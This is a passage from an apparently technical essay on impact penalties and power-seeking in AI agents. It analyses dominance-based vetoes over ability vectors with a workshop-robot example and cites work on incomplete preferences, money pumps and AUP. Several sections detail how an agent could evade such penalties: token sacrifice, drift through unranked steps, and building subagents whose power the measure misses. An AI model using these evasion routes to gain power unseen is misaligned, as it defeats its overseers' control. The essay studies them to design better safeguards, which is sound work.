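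Inertia is a separate assumption because a missing preference does not by itself favour the status quo. Sen, for instance, would accept either of two unranked options. Inertia also doesn't determine which alternative to choose when several beat the status quo. Ortoleva's *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (2008) adds a rule for this case. In his model, a person leaves the status quo only for something better under every distribution, then uses a single score to choose among the options that pass. He compares this with a model by Masatlioglu and Ok, which requires an improvement under every utility function in a set and so is closer to a panel of goals.

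A veto on an AI agent can use the same two stages, with the task reward as the score. But Bewley's decision-maker leaves the status quo only if there is a positive reason to do so on every view. A strict veto against losses requires only that no ability falls, and the agent's reason for acting comes from the task.

Bewley's rule can also favor a gamble over the status quo when it favors neither of the gamble's possible results. Suppose a second refit, for bicycles, is worth 3 if the next job is furniture and 9 if it is bicycles. The owner can't rank this refit against the status quo either. But a coin toss between the two refits is worth 5.5 on average whichever job comes, so the owner prefers it to the status quo. Like limits on average losses, a panel that judges expected abilities has the same loophole unless the designers apply the veto to each possible outcome.

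Worst-case rules resemble vetoes but rank every pair of options. An owner who judges each option by its lowest expected value ranks the refit, at 3.8, below the status quo. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a worst-case rule that adds the lowest of other agents' possible future returns to the acting agent's reward. This requires a common scale for everyone's returns. If one person will get 0 whatever happens and nobody can get less, the minimum is always 0 and gives the agent no reason to avoid harming anyone else. A veto avoids this problem because it compares each goal only with its own default.

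### Committees of utilities

John Wentworth's blog post *Why Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. The agent in its example prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over pizzas describes this behaviour. If one topping had a higher utility, the agent would swap the other for it, and if they were tied, it would be willing to swap them back and forth for free.

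A committee of two does describe it. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and each approves any change that does not lower its own utility. The post argues that committees requiring unanimous approval can represent any consistent preferences, meaning those without cycles. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is enough, and its smallest size is the order dimension.

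The post does not deal with uncertainty, which it calls a wide-open problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues had already supplied part of an answer. They represent a partial ordering with a set of expected utilities, and each member of the committee can have one of them. But the representation does not include a status quo, so it does not explain why the agent should stay put when members disagree.

An ability vector works like such a committee, with one member per auxiliary goal. The agent's starting state determines which actions the committee permits. A strict veto against losses stops the robot from replacing the bicycle stands with benches. If the robot starts in the refitted workshop, the same veto stops it from bringing the stands back, because the furniture entry would fall from 8 to 5. These two results are consistent, but they don't show whether an agent could get around the veto through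 a sequence of choices. The veto also gives a lot of influence to whoever arranged the workshop before the robot arrived.

### Why a partial ranking gives some group a joint veto

Designers might hope to combine the goals' rankings in a way that leaves fewer gaps than dominance but needs no weights. A result by Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, limits how far they can go. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of individuals, over at least three options, into one collective ranking. Weymark keeps three of its conditions:

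- **Unlimited domain:** the rule works for every combination of complete individual rankings.
- **Independence:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective.

Arrow proved that if the collective ranking must also be complete and transitive, one individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Weymark drops completeness but keeps transitivity, and proves that there is then exactly one group, called an oligarchy, whose members prevail whenever they all agree. If any member prefers $x$ to $y$, the collective can't rank $y$ at least as high as $x$, so when two members have opposite preferences over $x$ and $y$, the collective leaves $x$ and $y$ unranked.

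The proof starts with the smallest group that prevails whenever its members agree. Suppose some members prefer the refit to doing nothing, the others don't, and the collective ranks doing nothing at least as high as the refit. Unlimited domain lets us choose where everyone ranks breaking the saw, a third option. The members who prefer the refit rank breaking the saw between the refit and doing nothing, the other members rank it last, and everyone outside the group ranks it above doing nothing.

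The whole group prefers the refit to the broken saw, so the collective does too. By transitivity, the collective must also prefer doing nothing to the broken saw. But only the members who did not support the refit have that preference. They have prevailed against everyone else on this pair, and Weymark shows that a group that prevails this way on one pair prevails on every pair. That contradicts the assumption that the original group was the smallest.

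In a panel of auxiliary goals, each goal ranks positions by attainable utility. If the rule must treat all goals alike, the oligarchy is the whole panel. If the rule must also rank one position above another whenever no goal ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher, the only possible rule is dominance. Designers can leave fewer pairs of positions unranked by giving vetoes to fewer goals, but the goals without vetoes then have less protection. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power widely and making the collective ranking as complete as possible.

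The theorem does not cover AUP or relative reachability, because they use the sizes of changes as well as the rankings. Majority voting uses only rankings, but it can produce cycles, as it did in the workshop. Designers may not need unlimited domain. If abilities usually rise and fall together, many combinations of rankings never arise, and a rule that works only for the combinations that do arise might leave fewer gaps.

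A veto in Weymark's sense only stops the collective from ranking a pair against a member's preference. Whether it also stops the agent depends on whether the rule is permissive or strict.

### Paralysis and badly chosen goals

A strict veto blocks more useful actions as the panel grows. If each goal objects to a useful action with probability $p$, independently of the others, the action passes with probability

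$$(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is 60 percent for ten goals, 21 percent for thirty and 0.6 percent for a hundred. Correlation between goals slows the decline. Karni and Vierø (2021) find the same tendency in a simple portfolio problem, where investors with more incomplete preferences show more inertia.

A large enough panel can reject almost any gamble. Suppose its members' opinions of the present workshop cover the whole range from barely better than a ruin to almost as good as the ideal. They consider a plan that has a 99.9 percent chance of producing the ideal workshop and otherwise leaves a ruin. Some members value the present workshop at more than 99.9 percent of the ideal, so they object. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with a similar set of utilities, in which no gamble between the best and worst prizes is comparable with the middle prize, whatever the odds.

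Panels of language models give some idea of how often a unanimity rule prevents a decision. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports results for four models that answer a question only if enough of them agree. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the panel answered 33 percent of questions when it needed unanimity and 50 percent when it needed three votes, and every answer it gave was correct under both rules. On OlympiadBench, another benchmark, relaxing the rule raised the share of questions answered from 53 to 72 percent and lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 88.8 percent. Unanimity would probably be rarer among auxiliary goals, because designers choose them partly for their differences, while the models all had the same task of finding the correct answer.

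An agent that never departs from the default can look successful if designers count only mistakes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) evaluates methods for improving on a fixed baseline by how often the chosen policy is worse than the baseline and how often it is better. An agent that always stays with the baseline has a rate of zero for both.

One badly chosen goal can stop all work. If the panel includes keeping the woodpile at its present height, a strict veto against losses stops the robot from making any picture frames. If it includes having ten finished frames on the shelf, a strict veto against gains does the same, because each frame brings the robot closer to ten. A strict veto over Turner and colleagues' 30 random goals would probably have immobilised their gridworld agents, since nearly every step makes some goal slightly easier or harder.

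Under a permissive veto, a badly chosen goal can allow a harmful action. For example, if the panel includes the goal of leaving every key on its hook, the objections to gains are no longer unanimous, so the robot may take the master key.

Sometimes no goal triggers a veto when one is needed. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical question-answering systems that accept an answer if repeated samples agree. On one dataset, 13.4 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. This can happen because the same misconception affects every sample. A panel of goals has a similar weakness if designers calculate all the attainable utilities with one model of the world. If that model omits that the master key starts the machines, it may show no gain for any goal, and adding more goals won't help.

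### When doing nothing is dangerous

A veto can be no safer than its default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Suppose the agent's abilities are (0,0,0) after a crash and (5,5,5) if it follows the road. Steering raises every entry, so it violates a rule against gains for every goal. Both the permissive and the strict veto then block steering, and the car crashes. Under an impact penalty, a large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty for steering.

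A veto against losses allows the agent to steer, but it also allows any other action that leaves the agent's abilities at least as great as they would be after a crash, such as forcing a cyclist off the road.

These are also the workshop robot's ability vectors after accepting shutdown and after blocking the off-switch. The designers want the robot to accept shutdown but not a crash. A rule based only on ability vectors cannot distinguish the two cases, because the relevant difference is that people chose the shutdown but not the crash.

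People's tendency to stay with the default is also an unreliable guide to safety. Ortoleva describes an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which participants tended to keep an option with unknown odds even when they could exchange it for one with known odds.

A better default may be a policy with a track record. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, start with a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of decisions made under a baseline policy $\pi_b$ and several reward functions. A new policy $\pi$ is admissible if

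$$P\big(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \text{ for every } k \;\big|\; \mathcal{D}\big) > 1 - \delta,$$

where $J_k$ is the expected total reward for objective $k$, $\zeta$ is a tolerance and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. This is a strict veto against losses, although it protects the rewards that the policy will earn and not what the agent could achieve if it changed goals. Among the admissible policies, the agent maximises a weighted sum with weights that the user chooses.

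The baseline policy is always admissible, so the agent always has a policy it can follow. The veto still protects each objective if the user chooses the weights badly. Satija and colleagues show that this protection can fail if the safety test also uses the weighted sum. They tested the method in a gridworld and on records of patients with sepsis, where the task was to learn when to give intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In a hospital, following an established treatment policy is a much more sensible default than withholding treatment.

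This approach needs records of similar situations. The designers of the self-driving car could use records of careful human driving, but comparable records may not exist for an agent doing a new kind of work. The test is also easy to pass if the baseline policy is bad.

### Ways to loosen a veto

Tolerances let a goal object only to changes above a certain size. They work like limits on each goal's loss, and they have the same problem with units. They can also add up. The method from Satija and colleagues restricts how far the agent may depart from the baseline in each state, with a parameter $\epsilon$, and guarantees that no objective falls by more than

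$$\frac{\epsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the maximum value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, this still allows a loss of a tenth of the maximum value.

Designers can also accept a new policy in some states and keep the baseline in others, rather than accept or reject the whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) finds that the standard robust test can be too conservative, and proposes mixing the two policies according to the size of the possible error in each state. The workshop robot could then use a faster method for familiar frames and the staff's usual method for unfamiliar ones. Finding the best mixture is NP-hard, however, so designers have to rely on approximations.

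Another option is to restrict the panel. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is unsure which model of the world is correct. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, the agent considers the first three at $\beta = 0.95$ and the first two at $\beta = 0.85$. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experimental finding that planning for the worst possible case does more harm than good.

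A designer could restrict a panel of goals in the same way, by dropping goals that people are very unlikely to have. This requires estimating how likely each goal is, but only to decide which goals belong on the panel. The remaining goals keep equal vetoes, and a person whose goal was dropped loses all protection.

A quorum keeps every goal but requires $q$ objections to block an action:

$$\text{block } a \text{ if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{goal } i \text{ objects to } a] \geq q.$$

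The bracket counts 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise. A strict veto has $q = 1$ and a permissive veto has $q = n$. Any value of $q$ in between brings back a weighting, because each goal on the list has one vote. With the workshop's three goals, a majority rule against gains allows the refit, since only furniture objects. If the designers replace "furniture" with separate goals for chairs, tables and shelves, and the refit helps with all three, the rule blocks the same refit because three of the five goals now object. Splitting a goal in this way doesn't affect a strict or permissive veto, because either all of the new goals object or none of them does.

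Riella and Teper (2014) make the connection with weights explicit in *Probabilistic dominance and status quo bias*. In their model, a person will leave the status quo if the probability of a severe loss is not too high. Depending on its setup, the model can require unanimity or reduce to ordinary expected utility. A quorum resembles this test with equal probabilities for all goals, but it ignores the severity of losses. Under a rule that blocks an action only if it causes losses for a majority of goals, the robot could refit the workshop and scrap the bicycle tools, reducing bicycle repair to 0, because only that goal would suffer a loss.

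The robot could use the ordering without adding weights by refusing actions that are clear gains or clear losses of ability and asking the staff about unranked ones. It would then leave the key and the saw alone and ask about the refit. But with a long list of goals, the ordering might leave most actions unranked, and the staff would have to answer a question about each one.

Cohen and Hutter's agent also sometimes defers to a person, called a mentor, who then chooses the action. It is more likely to defer when it estimates that the mentor could get much more reward than its own pessimistic plan would. If the mentor were instead asked to approve the agent's plans, they might fail to recognise a dangerous plan that they would never have come up with themselves. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero, while the value of the agent's policy comes to at least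 match the mentor's. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The agent is an idealisation that would take too much computation to build exactly.

The number of referrals falls because the agent's leading models of the world converge on the truth as it makes observations. Auxiliary goals don't converge this way. However much the robot learns about the workshop, the refit still helps with furniture and hinders bicycle repair. The robot would ask fewer questions only if it learned from the answers which of these losses people will accept.

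## What escapes when unranked changes of power cost nothing

If people can't judge every unranked change, designers may adopt the permissive rule and leave those changes unpenalised. An agent that maximises its task reward then has a reason to look for ways to gain power that the ordering leaves unranked, and these are often easy to find.

### Token sacrifice

Suppose the workshop robot connects itself to every machine in the building. The machines help with furniture and bicycles but not with packing, so its abilities rise from (5,5,5) to (10,10,5). The new vector dominates the old one, so a permissive rule against gains blocks the action. If the robot also tears up a roll of packing paper, it ends up at (10,10,4.9). This is incomparable with (5,5,5), so the rule allows the two actions together.

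The rule gives the robot a reason to do damage. Without the rule, the robot would have connected itself to the machines and left the paper alone. A penalty that applies only to dominance has the same effect. If the penalty equals the absolute change whenever it applies, tearing up the paper lowers it from 10 to 0, even though the absolute change rises from 10 to 10.1.

The sacrifice has to be larger if the action helps with every goal. The master key takes the robot to (8,7,9), so tearing up some paper isn't enough. The robot has to bring at least one ability below 5, for instance by throwing away the bicycle tools until it can attain only 4.9 for repairs. This costs more than 2 points of ability, but it costs the robot nothing if its task is making picture frames. What matters to the robot is the task reward it gives up:

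$$\text{price of escape} = \min_i \, c_i(g_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain the action would bring for goal $i$, and $c_i(g_i)$ is the task reward the robot loses by lowering its ability for that goal by slightly more than $g_i$. Adding a goal never raises this minimum. With thirty auxiliary goals, at least one is probably irrelevant to picture frames.

### What a tolerance changes

A similar problem arises when researchers use dominance to search for good solutions. An option can be far worse than the others on one objective and still be kept because it is slightly better on another. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) describes several relaxed forms of dominance that address this. One adds a tolerance, so that small disadvantages no longer prevent one option from ranking above another.

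A tolerant rule against gains could block any action that raises some ability and lowers none by more than $\tau$. The table shows how far the robot's packing ability must fall before this rule allows the robot to connect itself to the machines. The table also includes a harmless action, clearing a bench for carpentry, which changes the robot's abilities to (5.2,5,4.9).

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Packing must fall below | Refit the workshop (8,2,5) | Clear a bench (5.2,5,4.9) |
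|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | Allow | Block |
| 2 | 3 | Allow | Block |
| 3 | 2 | Block | Block |
| 5 | No escape | Block | Block |

With a higher tolerance, the robot must lose more points to escape, but it can still do so until $\tau$ reaches 5. The robot has only 5 points to lose, so no loss is then large enough to excuse a gain. The rule blocks every gain and is the same as the strict rule. Tolerances between 0 and 5 therefore lie between the permissive and the strict rule, and the table shows that the rule blocks the bench at a much lower tolerance than it needs to block escape.

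Another relaxed form, which *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* calls α-dominance, limits the rate at which a loss on one objective can make up for gains on others. One way to apply this is to adjust the change for each goal by adding a tenth of the changes for all the others:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i + 0.1 \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_j.$$

The rule then blocks an action if no adjusted change is negative and at least one is positive. When the robot connects itself to the machines and tears up the paper, the adjusted change for packing is $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 0.9$, so the rule blocks it. To escape the rule, the robot would have to give up more than 1 point of packing. If its other abilities rose by more than 50 points in total, no loss of packing would be large enough. The refit and the cleared bench remain unranked, so the rule allows both.

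This seems a better repair than a fixed tolerance, because the necessary sacrifice grows with the gain. But each adjusted change is a weighted sum, so the designers have to decide how many points of furniture-making are worth a point of packing. Doubling the reward function for one goal would also change the rule.

### Drift through unranked steps

An agent can also gain power without sacrificing anything in the end. Suppose the robot first turns part of the bicycle corner into benches, then fits the benches with clamps that hold either wood or bicycles:

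$$(5,5,5) \to (9,4,5) \to (8,8,6).$$

The first step lowers bicycle repair and the second lowers furniture-making, so both are unranked, but the robot ends up better at all three goals than when it started. A permissive rule that compares each action with doing nothing at that step allows both steps, because the baseline moves to (9,4,5) after the first. The robot could repeat the pattern for as long as it found suitable changes.

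The same path in reverse defeats a permissive rule against losses. The robot can go from (8,8,6) to (9,4,5) and then to (5,5,5), and each step raises at least one ability.

AUP's stepwise baseline doesn't cause this problem, because AUP adds up the sizes of the changes. Before scaling, the two steps towards (8,8,6) have penalties of 5 and 6, while going there directly would have a penalty of 7. A detour can never be cheaper, since for every goal

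$$\sum_t |\Delta_{i,t}| \geq \Big|\sum_t \Delta_{i,t}\Big|,$$

where $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the change for goal $i$ at step $t$. A permissive rule has no sizes to add up, so it treats any number of unranked steps as free.

A fixed baseline catches the drift, because a rule that always compares the robot with (5,5,5) blocks the second step. But it also brings back the interference and offsetting that the stepwise baseline was meant to prevent. For example, if the baseline is the starting state and the staff install better machines, the robot may count as having gained power even if it does nothing.

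A fixed baseline also makes token sacrifice easier. Once the robot has reached (10,10,4.9), it can go on to (20,20,4.9) and beyond, because its packing ability is still below the original 5. A single sacrifice therefore permits every later gain. The stepwise baseline misses the drift, but it would block the move to (20,20,4.9), which dominates (10,10,4.9), so the robot would have to tear up more paper first.

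### Money pumps and the memory of refused options

Philosophers have debated a problem closely related to drift, the money pump, in which someone accepts a series of trades and ends up paying for what they could have kept for free. Suppose the workshop's owner prefers one position to another only if the first dominates the second. The owner might trade (5,5,5) for the refitted workshop at (8,2,5), since neither is better. The owner might then trade that for the workshop with the broken saw at (3,5,4), since those two are also unranked. After both trades, the owner has a broken saw and has gained nothing in return.

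Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this version doesn't force anyone to lose. The owner could have refused either trade, and a cautious owner would refuse the first because it can lead to something worse and to nothing better. He therefore constructs a version that exploits this caution. Let $A$ and $B$ be unranked, and suppose small payments don't change that. The owner has $A$ and knows that up to four offers are coming:

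1. Pay €1 to keep $A$ and end the offers, or continue.
2. Pay €2 to keep $A$ and end the offers, or continue.
3. Swap $A$ for $B$ and end the offers, or continue.
4. Keep $A$ for free, or swap it for $B$ and pay €1.

At the fourth offer the owner might choose either option. Continuing at the third offer therefore risks ending with $B$ minus €1, which is worse than $B$, and the other possible outcome is $A$, which isn't better than $B$. A cautious owner would take $B$ there. The second offer is then a choice between $A$ minus €2 and $B$, and the owner might again choose either. Continuing at the first offer risks $A$ minus €2 and can't lead to anything better than $A$ minus €1, so the owner pays €1 at once, even though refusing every trade would have kept $A$ for free.

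The argument assumes that a choice depends only on the options still available. Thornley (2023) rejects this assumption in *There are no coherence theorems* and proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them. An owner who follows this policy can swap (5,5,5) for the refit but will then refuse the broken saw.

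Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent turns down $A$ only if at least one later option isn't worse than $A$. Suppose it then has to choose between $B$ and $C$, and the policy rules out $B$ because $B$ is worse than $A$. $C$ can't be worse than $B$, because then both options would be worse than $A$ and the agent wouldn't have turned $A$ down.

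Gustafsson considers a similar policy, in which people keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He objects that a refused option is a sunk cost. At the fourth offer, the owner has no preference between keeping $A$ and taking $B$ minus €1, and it is hard to see why an expired offer should determine the choice.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes the memory policy. At each point the agent considers the plans that are currently acceptable and picks one that none of the others dominated earlier. He proves that agents following this rule avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, including in a broad class of problems with uncertainty. He also considers the worry that a growing memory will gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. For some cases where agents don't know which choices are coming, he proves that this doesn't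 happen unless new options appear. If they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far it goes.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are unstable. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Their utilities, with David's first, are (1,2) for mushroom, (3,1) for anchovy and (2,3) for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes the change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they waive these vetoes with suitable probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both gain, so they have a reason to sign a contract that in effect completes their joint preferences.

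Petersen rejects the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated plans. The disagreement seems to come partly from how the agents choose. David and John judge each trade by the pizza it gives them now, and the contract makes up for their lack of foresight, whereas Petersen's agents consider whole plans from the start. Wentworth and Lorell themselves call it odd for people to ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign contracts.

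The change from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni has the same structure as the robot's drift. David and John need a contract because their vetoes block both steps. A permissive rule against gains blocks neither step, so the robot can get the same benefit without a contract.

The workshop also differs from the money-pump debate because the incomplete ordering belongs to the penalty, while the robot choosing the trades ranks its actions by task reward. Thornley can answer the money-pump argument by saying that an agent with incomplete preferences *need not* take the losing path. That answer doesn't help designers of a penalty much, because a capable robot will take a permitted path if it leads to more reward.

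But designers don't have to settle whether memory is rational in order to use it. At each step the robot could have done nothing, so each stepwise baseline is an option it has turned down. A permissive rule with memory keeps these earlier baselines and compares every new position with all of them:

- **Against gains:** block the action if its ability vector dominates any vector on record.
- **Against losses:** block the action if any vector on record dominates its ability vector.

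This stops the drift to (8,8,6), because (5,5,5) is still on record. It also blocks the move from (10,10,4.9) to (20,20,4.9), so one sacrifice no longer exempts every later gain from the penalty. The robot can still go to (20,20,4.8) by tearing up more paper. If it halves the sacrifice each time, it will never give up more than 0.2 points in total, so memory does little to prevent token sacrifices.

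Memory works less well if other people change the workshop. Suppose the saw wears out by itself and the robot carries on working, so that (3,5,4) is recorded as an option it has turned down. If the staff then mend the saw, the robot is back at (5,5,5), which dominates (3,5,4). The rule against gains would block even sweeping the floor, because that would leave the robot at (5,5,5). Designers could delete old records whenever someone else changes the workshop, but the robot would then have a reason to get people to change it. Thornley's guarantee that some acceptable option always remains doesn't help, because it depends on knowing in advance which choices are coming.

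### Concentrated harm

A permissive rule against losses has its own version of token sacrifice. If the robot gets very slightly better at making furniture, it can reduce its other abilities to zero without penalty, because (5.1,0,0) is incomparable with (5,5,5). Likewise, if the entries are people's abilities, a change that leaves one person with nothing is unranked as long as someone else gains, however little.

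Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, study options of this kind, which they call dominance-resistant solutions. Such options do extremely well on some objectives and extremely badly on others, and a search based on dominance has great difficulty getting rid of them. The researchers measure this difficulty by the reciprocal of the probability that a random rival dominates the option. If there are three objectives and each rival's scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the measure gives these results:

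| Option's scores | Probability that a random rival dominates it | Dominance resistance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1/8 | 8 |
| (0.99, 0, 0) | 1/100 | 100 |
| (0.99, 0.99, 0) | 1/10,000 | 10,000 |

The third option has the worst possible score on one objective, yet it is over a thousand times as hard to dominate as the balanced one. If its first two scores were exactly 1, a random option would have no chance of dominating it. Zheng and colleagues find the same pattern in their test problems, where resistance to being dominated grows faster when an option is close to the limit on more objectives. So the options hardest to dominate score very well on most objectives and very badly on one.

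Such an option may be worth little. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a search for machine learning models that are both accurate and small. A tiny model with a large error tends to survive many rounds because few others are as small, even though no user would accept it.

The goal the agent abandons may well be the one people care about. The agent chooses what to give up by how much task reward it would lose, and it loses none by giving up things the reward function leaves out. In the vase example, a robot that needed to lower one ability would have a reason to break the vase even if the vase wasn't in the way.

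Averaging over many goals can also hide harm concentrated on a few of them, as it did in Nayebi's objective. A score that counts options without recording which ones they are can miss the harm altogether if a new option replaces the lost one. A limit on the loss for each goal catches such harm directly.

### Does the ordering work better in extreme cases?

These failures would matter less if the ordering still ranked the most dangerous gains as increases in power, and Tarsney gives some reason to think it might. Inclusion ranks absolute power above every other position, because an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain has every lottery available. He concludes that the gaps in the ordering may not make it much less useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

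A position slightly short of absolute power can still rank above others. Suppose the robot could make the workshop produce a chair or a bicycle for certain, but a parcel with a probability of at most 0.99. This position includes every position in which the probability of a parcel can't exceed 0.99. Likewise, the ability vector (10,10,9.9) dominates (5,5,5). To escape the penalty, the robot would have to give up about half of its ability to pack, so tearing up a roll of paper wouldn't be enough.

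How much the robot must give up to escape the penalty depends on where it starts. From (9,9,9) it can move to (10,10,8.9), which gives up very little. From (1,1,1) it has to move to something like (10,10,0.9), which gives up about nine tenths of what full power would offer for packing. A weak agent's sudden jump to great power is therefore the hardest change to disguise, and it is also the kind of power-seeking that worries people most.

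This is an advantage of the ordering, but not a reliable safeguard. A robot that cares only about picture frames can give up even a large amount of its ability to pack without losing anything it cares about. The original example of (10,10,4.9) could describe complete control over furniture and bicycles.

The ranking can also fail when the robot gives up very little, if it can already guarantee some outcome. Suppose it can currently guarantee a parcel and nothing else. If it then becomes able to guarantee a chair or a bicycle, but its chance of producing a parcel drops to 0.99, the two positions are unranked. For any goal with utilities between 0 and 1, the new position is worse by at most 0.01, and for some goals it is better by 1.

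Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power rests on continuity. Expected utility changes gradually as the set of lotteries changes, so a position slightly short of absolute power is nearly as attractive. Dominance, however, can change abruptly. The vector (10,10,5) ranks above (5,5,5), but (10,10,4.999) and (5,5,5) are unranked. An agent moving from (5,5,5) could therefore make its gain unranked by giving up a token amount of power on the third dimension, and by the same continuity this would barely lower its expected utility.

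A small tolerance closes part of this gap. In the guaranteed parcel example, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to rank the new position higher. The agent could still escape by giving up a little more, but the rule would at least catch near-absolute power that fell short by accident.

Tarsney expects the ordering to be much less informative in a world where many agents hold power and none can come close to controlling everything. There, gaining power usually carries risks and closes off other possibilities. A workshop robot and most other agents that designers might want to restrain in the near future are in this position, so most changes in their power will probably remain unranked.

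### The cost of penalising every unranked change

A strict rule against gains blocks (10,10,4.9), both steps of a drift that raises some ability each time, and near-absolute power of any shape, while a strict rule against losses blocks concentrated harm. But if most real choices involve trade-offs, as Tarsney accepts, a strict rule also blocks nearly everything else an agent does, including clearing a bench, and it blocks more as the list of goals grows.

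If unranked changes are penalized, the ordering gives no reason to penalize one more than another. Suppose each gets a penalty of 1, clearing the bench adds 0.1 to the robot's task reward, and connecting itself to the machines while tearing up the paper adds 3. The robot leaves the bench alone and takes control of the machines. A flat penalty stops only the unranked changes that add less reward than the penalty, and those that add more are likely to include the largest gains in power.

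Designers could instead set the penalty equal to the total gain in ability. It would then be 10 for the machines, 3 for the refit and 0.2 for the bench. At a penalty strength of 0.4, the robot would clear the bench and leave the machines alone. This works because the penalty has a size, but that size is a sum of the entries, so it depends on the units and weights designers choose for them. Setting a tolerance or an exchange rate requires fewer such choices, but still some.

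### Power held by a second agent

An agent can also get around a penalty by building a second agent, or subagent. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, and *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can build a subagent whose power doesn't appear in that measure. This problem is separate from unranked changes, and no method of ranking ability vectors would prevent it.

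In his gridworld, an agent earns its task reward when a robot first reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is for a robot to reach a red button. If the agent is $d$ steps away and has no help, its attainable utility for this goal is $\gamma^d$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a distance of ten steps, this is 0.35.

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent never receives a penalty for doing nothing. It can build a second robot and do nothing from then on, while the second robot does whatever the agent would have liked to do. Only building the robot could incur a penalty, and the agent avoids this by programming the robot to stand still for its first two turns. The agent's quickest way to get the red button pressed is then still to walk there itself, so its attainable utility hasn't changed.

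Looking further ahead doesn't always help. If the comparison simulates the agent following some other policy for several steps, the agent can program the second robot to keep the attainable utility constant whenever the agent follows that policy and to act freely otherwise. This trick fails if the simulated policy is to do nothing, because the real agent is also doing nothing, so the second robot can't tell the two situations apart. Armstrong treats that case as equivalent to a fixed inaction baseline from the moment the second robot exists.

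A fixed inaction baseline restricts the second robot somewhat but still leaves a loophole. If the agent walked past the red button at a distance of one step, its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. If the second robot walks past the button instead, while the agent stays ten steps away, the agent's attainable utility remains 0.35. This works only if the agent gives up control of the second robot, because if the agent could order it to press the button, that ability would count as the agent's own.

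Armstrong concludes that subagents allow an agent to become stronger than the penalty permits, but not weaker. An agent penalised for losing ability can't make up for the loss by building an independent robot, because it has to keep either the ability or control of the robot. He thinks the loophole undermines the purpose of AUP more than that of relative reachability, which penalises only losses.

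In the workshop, the robot could build a helper that takes the master key and refuses to share it. If the robot can still attain (5,5,5), its vector is *equal* to the baseline, so the strict rule, the permissive rule and AUP all treat this as no change. Token sacrifice does change the vector, and both AUP and a strict rule against gains detect that change.

Adding the helper's abilities to the vector would require a way to recognise helpers. Armstrong points out that the second robot could be mindless and roll straight to the blue button, like a boulder. It makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it pursued a different goal, but an agent can still act through a boulder by setting it rolling.

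An agent can do something similar without building anything, by restricting its own future actions. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then take the short route past the red button without becoming more able to reach it, because it can't turn towards the button. The penalty was meant to limit what the agent *could* do, but it only stops the agent from pressing the button.

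Measuring people's abilities instead of the robot's would avoid part of the problem. The staff lose access to the storerooms whether the robot or its helper has the key, so a vector of the staff's abilities would show the loss. The designers would still need a model that predicts what the helper will do. If the helper's work also made something easier for the staff, the change in their abilities would be unranked.
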